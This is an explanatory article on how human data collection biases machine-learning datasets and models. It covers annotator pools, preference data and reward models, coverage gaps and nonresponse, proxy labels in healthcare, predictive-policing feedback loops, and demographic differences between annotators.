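# Bias from human data collection, and whether diverse outside evaluators and secure data sharing reduce it

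## What does biased data mean, and how does the bias reach a model?

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that people have chosen and labelled. A label is the answer recorded for an item, such as "cat" for a photograph, "hate speech" for a post, or "response A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. The people who assign labels are called annotators, and a large dataset can need many of them. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a picture collection that shaped computer vision in the 2010s, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. Somebody also decided which pictures those workers would see, what to ask about them, and how to handle disagreements. Any of these decisions can bias the data, and a model trained on biased data tends to reproduce the bias.

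Proposed remedies include a more varied group of annotators, tests by independent outsiders, and controlled access to data too sensitive to publish. Detecting a bias, correcting the model and correcting the data are separate tasks, and a remedy may accomplish only one of them.

### One dataset from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of the same name from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The dataset contains preference data, which are human ratings or comparisons of a chatbot's responses that developers use to train chatbots. Each of its 40,476 samples has a conversation, two possible replies, and a score indicating which reply is better.

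The team first drew prompts from ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered before April 2023, and from WildChat-1M, a larger set that runs to April 2024. People who did not use chatbots in those years contributed no prompts. The team then balanced the sample by language, or by topic and difficulty, and removed material that looked unsafe. Seventeen models whose licences allowed commercial use generated the replies. The multilingual part covers 13 languages in roughly the same proportions as ShareGPT, so Chinese makes up 30.2% of it and Indonesian 2.1%.

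Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, then supplied the dataset's annotator pool of more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and code went to people who had worked as software engineers.

These annotators chose among six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both replies as invalid but could not call a tie. They also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words. The guidelines told them to penalise replies in the wrong language and to consider whether code had enough comments, so even an engineer who disliked comments was supposed to look for them. Instructions, wording, answer options and screen layout make up the annotation instrument. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean the effect of such collection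 methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

Last, the team combined the three to five scores for each sample into one, a step known as aggregation. It threw out any sample that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid reply. For each remaining sample, it kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, it dropped the sample; otherwise, it averaged and rounded them. Suppose five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, where a plus favours the second reply. The rule keeps the first three scores and records +2, so the final score doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred the first reply, one of them strongly.

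Wang and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that wide disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something. That is reasonable for a question about chemistry but much less so for a question of taste, where the dissenters may have missed nothing. The filter also inflates the dataset's agreement statistic, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team attributes this figure partly to the removal of outliers.

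The scores then train a reward model to predict which response people will rate higher. Developers usually build this model by modifying a language model to output a single number for each reply, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the numbers into probabilities. If reply A's number exceeds reply B's by d, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of zero gives 50%, a lead of one gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well.

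Bias gets through at this step because the reward model is fitted only to the recorded choices. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good replies 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer reply one point higher, exactly as it would if longer replies were better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator, or other source of feedback, used to judge it.

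### Three meanings of "biased"

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help solve any of them. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates female job candidates as less suitable than male ones. He tries the same fix, collecting more records of women, but nothing changes. His labels were human ratings of candidates, so the extra records only added more ratings of the same kind.

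At least three different things go by the name of bias here.

Biased data can mean data whose labels **depart from a known truth**, tending to err in one direction from an answer established by other evidence. For example, annotators of skin photographs might tend to mark cancers as harmless when biopsies confirm that they are cancers. This is close to the statistical meaning of bias, which *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts with random error that balances out on average.

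**Biased data can mean labels that differ from what a stated population would say.** No objective test can settle whether a joke is offensive, but researchers can ask what share of adults in Kenya, or of a platform's users, would call it offensive, and compare that with the labels. They can measure the gap only after specifying the population. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which applies survey research to training data, leaves open whether the right population is the people who use a model or the people it affects.

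Bias can appear in a trained model as **unequal performance across groups**. Such a disparity may be in an error rate, a selection rate or some other measured outcome. Disaggregated evaluation finds it by measuring performance separately for each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. If a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an overall accuracy of 90%.

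A dataset can have one of these without the others. Imagine 10,000 recordings of people reading aloud from a script, collected in a city where 5% of residents have a particular accent. The transcripts are correct because the script fixes the words, and any group of residents would transcribe the recordings the same way. The sample also matches the city, with 500 recordings in that accent. But a speech recogniser trained on this dataset gets 19 times as many examples of other speech, and may well make more errors on the minority's speech. Suresh and Guttag likewise argue that when a group forms 5% of the true distribution, a model trained on a faithful sample is likely to be less robust for that group.

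The obvious fix is to record extra minority speakers, which makes the dataset less representative of the city. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) explains that survey researchers sample rare groups in proportion to their share of the population, while machine-learning engineers often need more of them in training data.

Labels can also depart from a study's written definition in ways that may still match public opinion. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had crowd workers sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. The written definition of hate speech included language meant to humiliate or insult members of a targeted group. The workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as only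 offensive. That looks like a systematic mistake under the definition, though it might accurately reflect how the American public sorts insults. The labels can't show whether it does, because nobody drew a sample of the public. Kern and colleagues, who later reused some of these tweets, declined to treat the original labels as truth.

Differences in accuracy between groups can also be misleading. The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is about 85% accurate overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than $50,000, so predicting "below" was nearly always correct. The higher accuracy reflects the income gap and the choice of threshold, and doesn't show that the model treats either group well.

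### What survey research adds

Survey methodologists have spent decades cataloguing how a sample's answers can misrepresent a population. Their framework, Total Survey Error, divides the errors into representation, which concerns who ends up in the data, and measurement, which concerns how accurate the answers are. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) applies the framework to machine learning, and *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts et al., 2024) proposes a version called Total Machine Learning Error.

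| Kind of error | In a survey | In a labelled dataset | Where it could enter HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list from which researchers draw people omits part of the population | Some cases, or some possible annotators, have no route in | Prompts come only from people who used chatbots |
| Nonresponse | Chosen people do not answer, and they differ from those who do | Invited annotators decline, quit or skip items | Qualified engineers turn the work down |
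| Measurement | Answers differ from the true value | Labels differ from the judgement that the developer wanted | An annotator rewards fluency in place of correctness |
| Processing | Coding and cleaning alter the answers | Filtering and aggregation alter the labels | The rule deletes the scores of dissenters |

A survey normally has one sample, the respondents, but a labelled dataset has two, the items and the annotators. Coverage or nonresponse problems can affect either one. In a dataset of labelled tweets, for example, the tweets or the annotators can be unrepresentative even if the other sample is perfectly chosen, and the two problems need different fixes.

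The bias that nonresponse causes in an average equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who did not. This follows from a formula that Gruber and colleagues give. Suppose 30% of the people invited to judge a post accept, and 40% of them call it offensive, while 60% of those who declined would have called it offensive. The true figure for everyone invited is 54%, not the 40% found in the labels, so the bias is 0.7 × (40 − 60) = −14 percentage points. Inviting ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise, but the bias would stay the same if the pattern of refusals did.

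Measurement error is related to what survey researchers call a problem of validity. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), the term covers a question that measures a different concept from the one the researcher intended. The job-candidate ratings have this problem. Even if an annotator reports honest impressions with perfect consistency, the labels record those impressions and not how qualified the candidates are, which is what the developer wanted to measure.

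Surveys and models also have different purposes. A survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a model learns a pattern to apply to new cases. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter conclude that the labels on any single item matter less than the answers to a single survey question, as long as the labels across all items reflect the population's views. The labels on each item still matter, because a group missing from the annotator pool is missing from every item.

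### Random and systematic error

Whether more data helps depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits an annotator's error into three parts, using a fact-checking task as an example. Some error comes from the item, as when both annotators mark the false claim that a study proves coffee cures depression as "unverifiable". Some comes from the annotator, as when a person without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. The rest is momentary, such as a mistake made when tired on a question about Venus. For matters of opinion, the paper allows each annotator a personal truth, made up of a shared reading of the item plus that person's own stable deviation from it, so disagreement need not be error.

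For a yes-or-no question with a right answer, take three annotators who each err 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote goes wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one person. The error rate falls to 5.8% with five annotators and 1.2% with eleven.

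Even random labelling mistakes can bias a dataset when one answer is rare. Suppose 5% of scans show a tumour and a single annotator labels each scan, with the same 20% chance of error. Then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of scans will be labelled as showing a tumour, because most of the mistakes are made on healthy scans, which are far more numerous. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators lowers this to 14.4%, still nearly three times the true rate. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on such labels learns the distorted probabilities, and that a larger sample does not correct them. If the error rate is the same for every scan, the probabilities still rank the scans in the right order, so the model can pick out those most in need of a doctor. The ranking can be wrong if annotators make more mistakes on one group's scans than on another's.

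Systematic error goes in the same direction across annotators or cases. If all three annotators get the same 20% of items wrong, because the instructions misled them or because they hold the same mistaken belief, the majority vote is also wrong on 20% of items, and it would be with three hundred annotators. Errors in real pools are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. If everyone gets the same 10% of items wrong and the rest of each person's 20% error is independent, the vote of three annotators is wrong on 13.1% of items, and adding more annotators can't bring that below 10%.

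Agreement statistics are misleading here. Two of these annotators give the same answer on 68% of items if their errors are independent, and on every item if their errors are fully shared. The dataset with shared errors therefore looks more reliable, even though its majority labels are worse.

Testing the model on held-back items from the same dataset does not expose the problem either, because the same annotators labelled those items. A model that has learned their shared mistake perfectly scores 100% on that test, while one that always gives the true answer scores 80%. A developer who trusts the test will therefore discard the accurate model.

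## Which people and cases never enter the data?

Coverage gaps and nonresponse can skew a dataset even if every label in it is correct. People and cases can also go missing because an official or clinician decides not to test, search or record them. When that happens, the person often still appears in the data, but with the wrong label.

### Sources that leave people out

TIMIT is a collection of American speech from the late 1980s, and one of the oldest benchmarks in speech recognition. Most of its 630 speakers worked for Texas Instruments, according to *Datasets*. About 70% were men, 578 were White and 26 were Black. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing difficulties, but left those recordings off the published disc. Early speech recognisers had marked racial and demographic biases, and TIMIT was a poor tool for discovering them because only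 11 of its speakers were Black women and each speaker read only ten sentences.

ImageNet's makers found their pictures by typing category names into search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, so a photograph that nobody had uploaded, or that the search did not return, could not enter the dataset. ImageNet's large international workforce could judge only the pictures that the search had found. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) report that the images in object-recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries. They also cite studies that found too few darker-skinned people in datasets for analysing faces and for training self-driving cars to detect pedestrians.

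The choice of categories also affects who enters the data. The best-known version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

A test set from a different population than the training set can expose a gap in coverage. The US standards agency NIST once published a collection of handwritten digits with training examples from Census Bureau employees and test examples from high-school students. MNIST, a very widely used benchmark made from these digits, shuffled the two sources together, so a model's test score no longer measured how well it read the handwriting of people unlike those in its training data.

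### People who decline to answer

For a prediction contest that began in 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers. The ratings covered 17,770 films, so the data included about 1.2% of the ratings those subscribers could have given. Subscribers chose what to rate, and people tend to watch films they expect to like. A horror film's average rating therefore probably reflects the taste of horror fans more than that of subscribers in general.

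Voluntary surveys have the same weakness, and weighting the answers fixes only part of it. Suppose a company asks 1,000 younger and 1,000 older customers whether its voice assistant understands them, and 400 younger and 100 older customers reply. The company can count each older customer's answer four times to restore the balance of ages. This works if the older customers who replied resemble those who did not. But suppose the assistant misunderstands half of the older customers, and most of that half have given up on it. If 5% of them reply, against 15% of the satisfied ones, the company receives 25 complaints and 75 favourable answers. It will estimate the failure rate among older customers at 25% instead of 50%, and weighting by age will not correct the error. Surveys that ask people to volunteer their race or gender, such as LinkedIn's survey of its members, carry the same risk.

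Reporting a crime is also voluntary. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) cite US survey estimates that victims report 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. They also cite a study in which 44% of assaults were reported when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. Police officers can then decline to record a report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes findings from Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

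Akpinar and her co-authors simulated what happens when software learns from such reports. They took crime and reporting rates for Bogotá's districts from a survey of about 10,000 residents. They then generated artificial crimes, deleted those that victims would not have reported, and trained a model to predict where crime would concentrate. The predicted hotspots shifted away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts with medium or high crime and more reporting. The team deliberately used similar models to generate and predict the crimes, so a badly chosen model is unlikely to explain the shift.

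### Patients whom nobody tests

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with the same illness. Doctors test 80% of the sick patients in group A and 60% in group B. The test is perfect, and the hospital records everyone without a positive result as healthy. Its records then show illness rates of 8% and 6%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained on these records therefore gives people in group B lower risk scores. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, they may test even fewer people in group B.

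The hospital can't detect this error from its records, because they would show the same figures if the true rates were 8% and 6% and doctors had caught every case. If the hospital knew that doctors had tested 80% of the sick people in one group and 60% in the other, it could divide 8% by 0.8 and 6% by 0.6 to recover the true rate of 10%. But it can't calculate those testing rates without a count of the sick people nobody tested, which it doesn't have.

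Leaving untested patients out of the training data does not solve the problem. If doctors also test 180 of the 900 healthy patients in each group, 80 of the 260 tested patients in group A are ill (31%), compared with 60 of 240 in group B (25%). The false gap remains, and both rates are now far higher than the true rate among all patients.

Developers often do label untested patients as negative, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. They measured how testing differed between Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, against 60.5% of Black patients' visits. The typical White patient was nine years older, however, and might have needed more tests. The team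 therefore paired each visit by a Black patient, where it could, with one by a White patient of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan, with much smaller gaps:

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Gap in Boston (points) | Gap in Michigan (points) |
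|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture, for serious infection | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

These differences are much smaller than the gap between 80% and 60% in the invented example, but the blood-culture gap is still about 8% of the White patients' rate. If doctors in Boston missed infections in the same proportion, the records would understate Black patients' infection rate by about 8% relative to White patients'. The troponin difference is in the opposite direction, so the same hospital's records could understate infections in one group and heart damage in the other.

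Chang and colleagues could not tell which patients were actually ill. The extra blood cultures may have caught infections or been unnecessary. Triage scores may also contain racial bias, but the results were similar when the team matched patients without using the scores.

### When cost stands for need

When nobody has recorded what a developer wants to predict, the developer may use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had trained it to predict health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs, at least partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than their illnesses warranted.

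The algorithm predicted costs, the task its developers had set, equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Checking its predictions against recorded costs would therefore have revealed no problem. Obermeyer's team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports.

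*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the team went on to develop a fairer and more accurate algorithm, and notes that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. Other researchers have built on the case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks developers whether the quantity they predict is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The developers of the AEquity tool used the same kind of data to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased label. But even a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it depends on who gets tested.

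When a model predicts a proxy, giving it more input data can make its predictions a worse guide to the real outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crimes. For example, two people might each have three past arrests, but one lives where 60% of offences lead to arrest and the other where 30% do, so they have probably committed about five and ten offences respectively. If both move halfway towards an average of four offences in the next period, the first will commit 4.5 and the second 7, but their expected arrests will be 2.7 and 2.1. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested again, but a judge who reads that rating as a forecast of crime will wrongly expect the first person to commit more offences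 than the second.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a developer should leave out an input if it pushes the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions when the other inputs are held fixed. Applying this rule requires a judgement about the true outcome, which the data do not contain, so when they tried it on 25,918 felony arrests from a US county, they had to simulate who would go on to offend.

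### Patrols that generate their own records

Police records depend on where officers go, and some departments use those records to decide where to send officers next. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading seller of predictive-policing software. The algorithm would have sent officers to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of White residents', despite similar estimated drug use.

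Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. These extra crimes entered the data each day, and the predictions increasingly concentrated on the places officers were already visiting.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model the loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day, a ball is drawn at random, and a single officer goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of the same colour is added to the urn. Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, balls are at first added for B and A in a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the difference in crime. But the officer then visits B more often and is still more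 likely to find crime on each visit there, so the ratio rises above 11 to 10. B's share of the urn keeps growing, and in the long run the officer goes only to B.

In their simulation with Oakland data, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier of two areas, and eventually all of them did.

These results assume that every record comes from a patrol, but victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police and officers on the scene report only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for records that combine patrols' discoveries with residents' reports. With the Oakland rates and equal weight on each source, the busier area's long-run share is about 60%. With a weight of only 6% on discoveries, it is 56.9%, which is almost exactly right. The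 loop may therefore be weak for burglary and much stronger for drug offences, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. The formula also assumes that residents' reports match the true pattern of crime, which the Bogotá simulation gives reason to doubt.

PredPol has made a similar defence, stating that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, as Akpinar and colleagues note. The Markup (2021) adds that the Oakland research involved none of PredPol's predictions. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data included incident reports as well as arrests, and that reports are also likely to be biased. Her reply supports her general point about skewed records, but it doesn't establish how strong the feedback loop is for the crimes that PredPol does predict.

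*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) reports the main evidence on PredPol's side, a field experiment by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded the company. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, each day was randomly assigned to use patrol maps from either the algorithm or a human analyst. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. This is decent evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but it does little to show whether either map matched the true pattern of crime, because the analysts could also draw on police records.

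In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues compared the software with older methods over a longer period, though only in simulation. They ran PredPol's method and two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping for 300 simulated days in Baltimore, under eight sets of conditions. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five of the eight. However, its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight, while those of the two hot-spot methods did so in six and three. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols drifted mainly towards Black neighbourhoods, and with records of all crimes they mostly drifted towards White ones. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and the crime. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred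 and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it omits the skew already in the records.

Similar loops could arise when software selects people instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence-plate records and flags vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. If an agency judged such a system only by the stops it prompted, the agency would learn nothing about the drivers the system never flagged.

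### What better labelling cannot repair

More careful annotators can correct wrong answers about the cases they are given, but they cannot supply the speakers missing from TIMIT or the customers who ignored a survey. They also cannot tell from a hospital file whether an untested patient was ill. Correcting these errors requires new data from the people the first collection missed.

In the invented hospital, 740 patients in group A went untested, 20 of them sick, and 760 in group B went untested, 40 of them sick. Testing a random half of the untested patients in each group would find about 10 cases in A and 20 in B, and doubling those numbers would give a fair estimate of the cases missing from the records. But the hospital would have to test hundreds of people without a medical reason, and it could not do this for patients who came in years ago.

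A police department can partly correct the feedback from patrols without new data, because it knows where it sent its officers. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit. Suppose officers spend 90 days in one district and 10 in another, and find a crime on half of the days in each. They record 45 crimes in the first and 5 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves 4.5 in each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates. In simulations, patrols using this method settled near the right shares, but the researchers warn that it may fail if officers or residents record crime unevenly.

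A proxy label is easier to replace when somebody has recorded a better one, such as patients' chronic conditions instead of the cost of their care. Police files contain no better label for crimes that nobody reported or noticed. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes flagging areas whose reporting patterns differ from similar areas, but cautions that this does not estimate the missing crime. Surveys of victims can estimate it, but seldom in enough local detail. The US survey covers about 95,000 households, and its published reporting rates are for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which is too coarse to correct a map of one city.

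## How much does it matter who does the labelling?

Two annotators can disagree about a post because they belong to different groups or because one is habitually stricter than the other. In a large pool, only the group difference is likely to bias the labels. For example, if older people find posts more offensive than younger people do and most of the annotators are young, the labels would probably be too lenient by older people's standards.

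### Differences across tasks

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited people for four tasks in the same way. They hired 1,484 people through the crowd-work site Prolific, matching the US population by sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 annotations for a dataset called POPQUORN. Of these people, 262 rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, 506 rated the politeness of 3,718 emails, 459 answered 1,000 questions by highlighting words in a passage, and 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite.

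The table gives average differences between groups on the same items. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The reading score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means highlighting exactly the right words. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant in the original analysis.

| Annotators compared | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
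| Black with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| White with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Hispanic with Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.15 |
| Aged 60–64 with the youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Graduate degree with high school | +0.05 (n.s.) | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Gender made little difference on any of the three tasks, and education mattered for politeness but hardly for offensiveness. Unlike the other two tasks, the reading questions have right answers, so a lower score means more mistakes. Pei and Jurgens connect the gaps in reading scores to unequal schooling in the US. But when they checked 50 mismatched answers by hand, they found 8 where an annotator was right and the answer key was wrong.

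The Reddit comments already had scores from an earlier project. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and Pei and Jurgens concluded that White people had probably supplied most of the original scores. But 197 of the 262 annotators were White, so a typical comment had six or seven White ratings and perhaps one or two from any other group. Averaging fewer ratings gives a noisier result, which lowers its correlation with the old scores. If a single rating is as unreliable as the study's agreement statistic of 0.29 suggests, one rating from a person who judged exactly as White annotators do would correlate with the old scores at only about 0.42. Much of the gap could therefore come from having so few ratings per comment from Black and Asian annotators.

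Group differences also appear outside text. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39,365 five-point ratings of computer-generated speech. Men's ratings averaged 2.988 and women's 2.886. The gap was 0.167 for the worst clips and 0.030 for the best. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the listener's gender accounts for roughly 0.2% of the variation.

Ren and colleagues trained a model on the averaged ratings. Its mean squared error was 0.372 against men's ratings and 0.430 against women's. They conclude that it had learned men's standards, even though the average clip had more female listeners than male ones. The numbers don't support this conclusion very well. A model that matched men's average level exactly would be about 0.1 points too high for women, which would explain only 0.01 of the 0.058 difference in squared error. Women's ratings were also more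 spread out, which makes them harder to predict. The team then built a model with separate outputs for men and women. The error on women's ratings fell to 0.366, but the new model's ordinary output for all listeners predicted those ratings equally well.

### Separating the group from the individual

Researchers usually estimate group differences with a regression, which splits each rating into parts:

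rating = overall average + group effect + annotator's own leaning + item's level + remainder

Suppose the average rating is 2. A harsh comment might add 1.5, the annotator's age group 0.2 and the annotator's personal strictness 0.6, for a total of 4.3. If the annotator chose 4, these effects leave −0.3 unexplained. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a crossed random-effects model, a regression with separate terms for annotator and item, to ratings of dialogues.

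Pei and Jurgens's regression included a term for the item but not for the annotator. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, so the analysis treated 50 ratings from one strict person much as if they came from 50 strict people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the offensiveness analysis with an annotator term. The estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators hardly changed, from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. No group difference remained statistically significant. The 95% range for the Black–Asian difference runs from about −0.13 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one.

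The rise in the standard error shows how much individuals differ. When each person supplies m answers, the squared standard error of a group difference is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if every answer came from a different person, where r is the share of variation due to stable differences between people. Survey researchers call this factor the design effect. In POPQUORN the factor is about 12.8 and m is about 50, which makes r about 0.24. So after accounting for differences between comments, roughly a quarter of the remaining variation in offensiveness ratings arises because some annotators are consistently stricter than others.

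More ratings from the same people would hardly have helped, since having each annotator rate 500 comments instead of 50 would have reduced the standard error by only about 3%. The study would have needed about 1,500 annotators for this task, instead of 262, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.19. The speech study has the same weakness, because its significance test treats ratings from the same listener as independent.

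### How much individuals vary

How much of the variation in ratings comes from the annotator depends heavily on the task. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. The annotator's identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, and differences in how individual annotators reacted to specific items accounted for another 22.9%. The items themselves accounted for only 7.3%, and most of the rest was noise. The ratings were meant to compare language models, but a separate calculation found that the choice of model accounted for just 0.7% of the total variation. Dropping one annotator could change which model won, and one model ranged from first place to last. Estimates from three people are very rough, but they show how fragile such a ranking is.

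*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern. Annotators scored answers to health questions for correctness. Differences between questions explained about 34% of the variation in scores, while differences between annotators explained about 1%. Annotators have less room for personal taste when a task has an agreed standard of correctness.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 US crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed. Workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. On offensive language, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%. Much of the apparent disagreement between people on difficult items therefore comes from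 individuals answering inconsistently, which can't be explained by who the annotators are.

### Politics, attitudes and expertise

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on annotator disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. It also reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity. For example, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, but posts in African American English as more toxic. The political makeup of an annotator pool can therefore shift toxicity ratings in different directions depending on the post.

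Sometimes the relevant expertise is local knowledge. Xu and Jurgens report that people from the communities concerned label gang-related posts differently from academic annotators. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, demographic traits don't consistently explain who disagrees.

Maurer and her co-authors looked for such effects in four datasets of harmful language, using regressions that shrink weak and uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and another dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these two differences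 and might find no effect.

Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from many countries, into two equal groups with similar demographics. How much annotators valued protecting vulnerable people predicted their ratings in both groups, but only about half of the effects found in one group also appeared in the other. In the fourth dataset, the only annotator traits with a clear effect in all three subsets were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. This is unsurprising, since both questions nearly repeat the toxicity rating.

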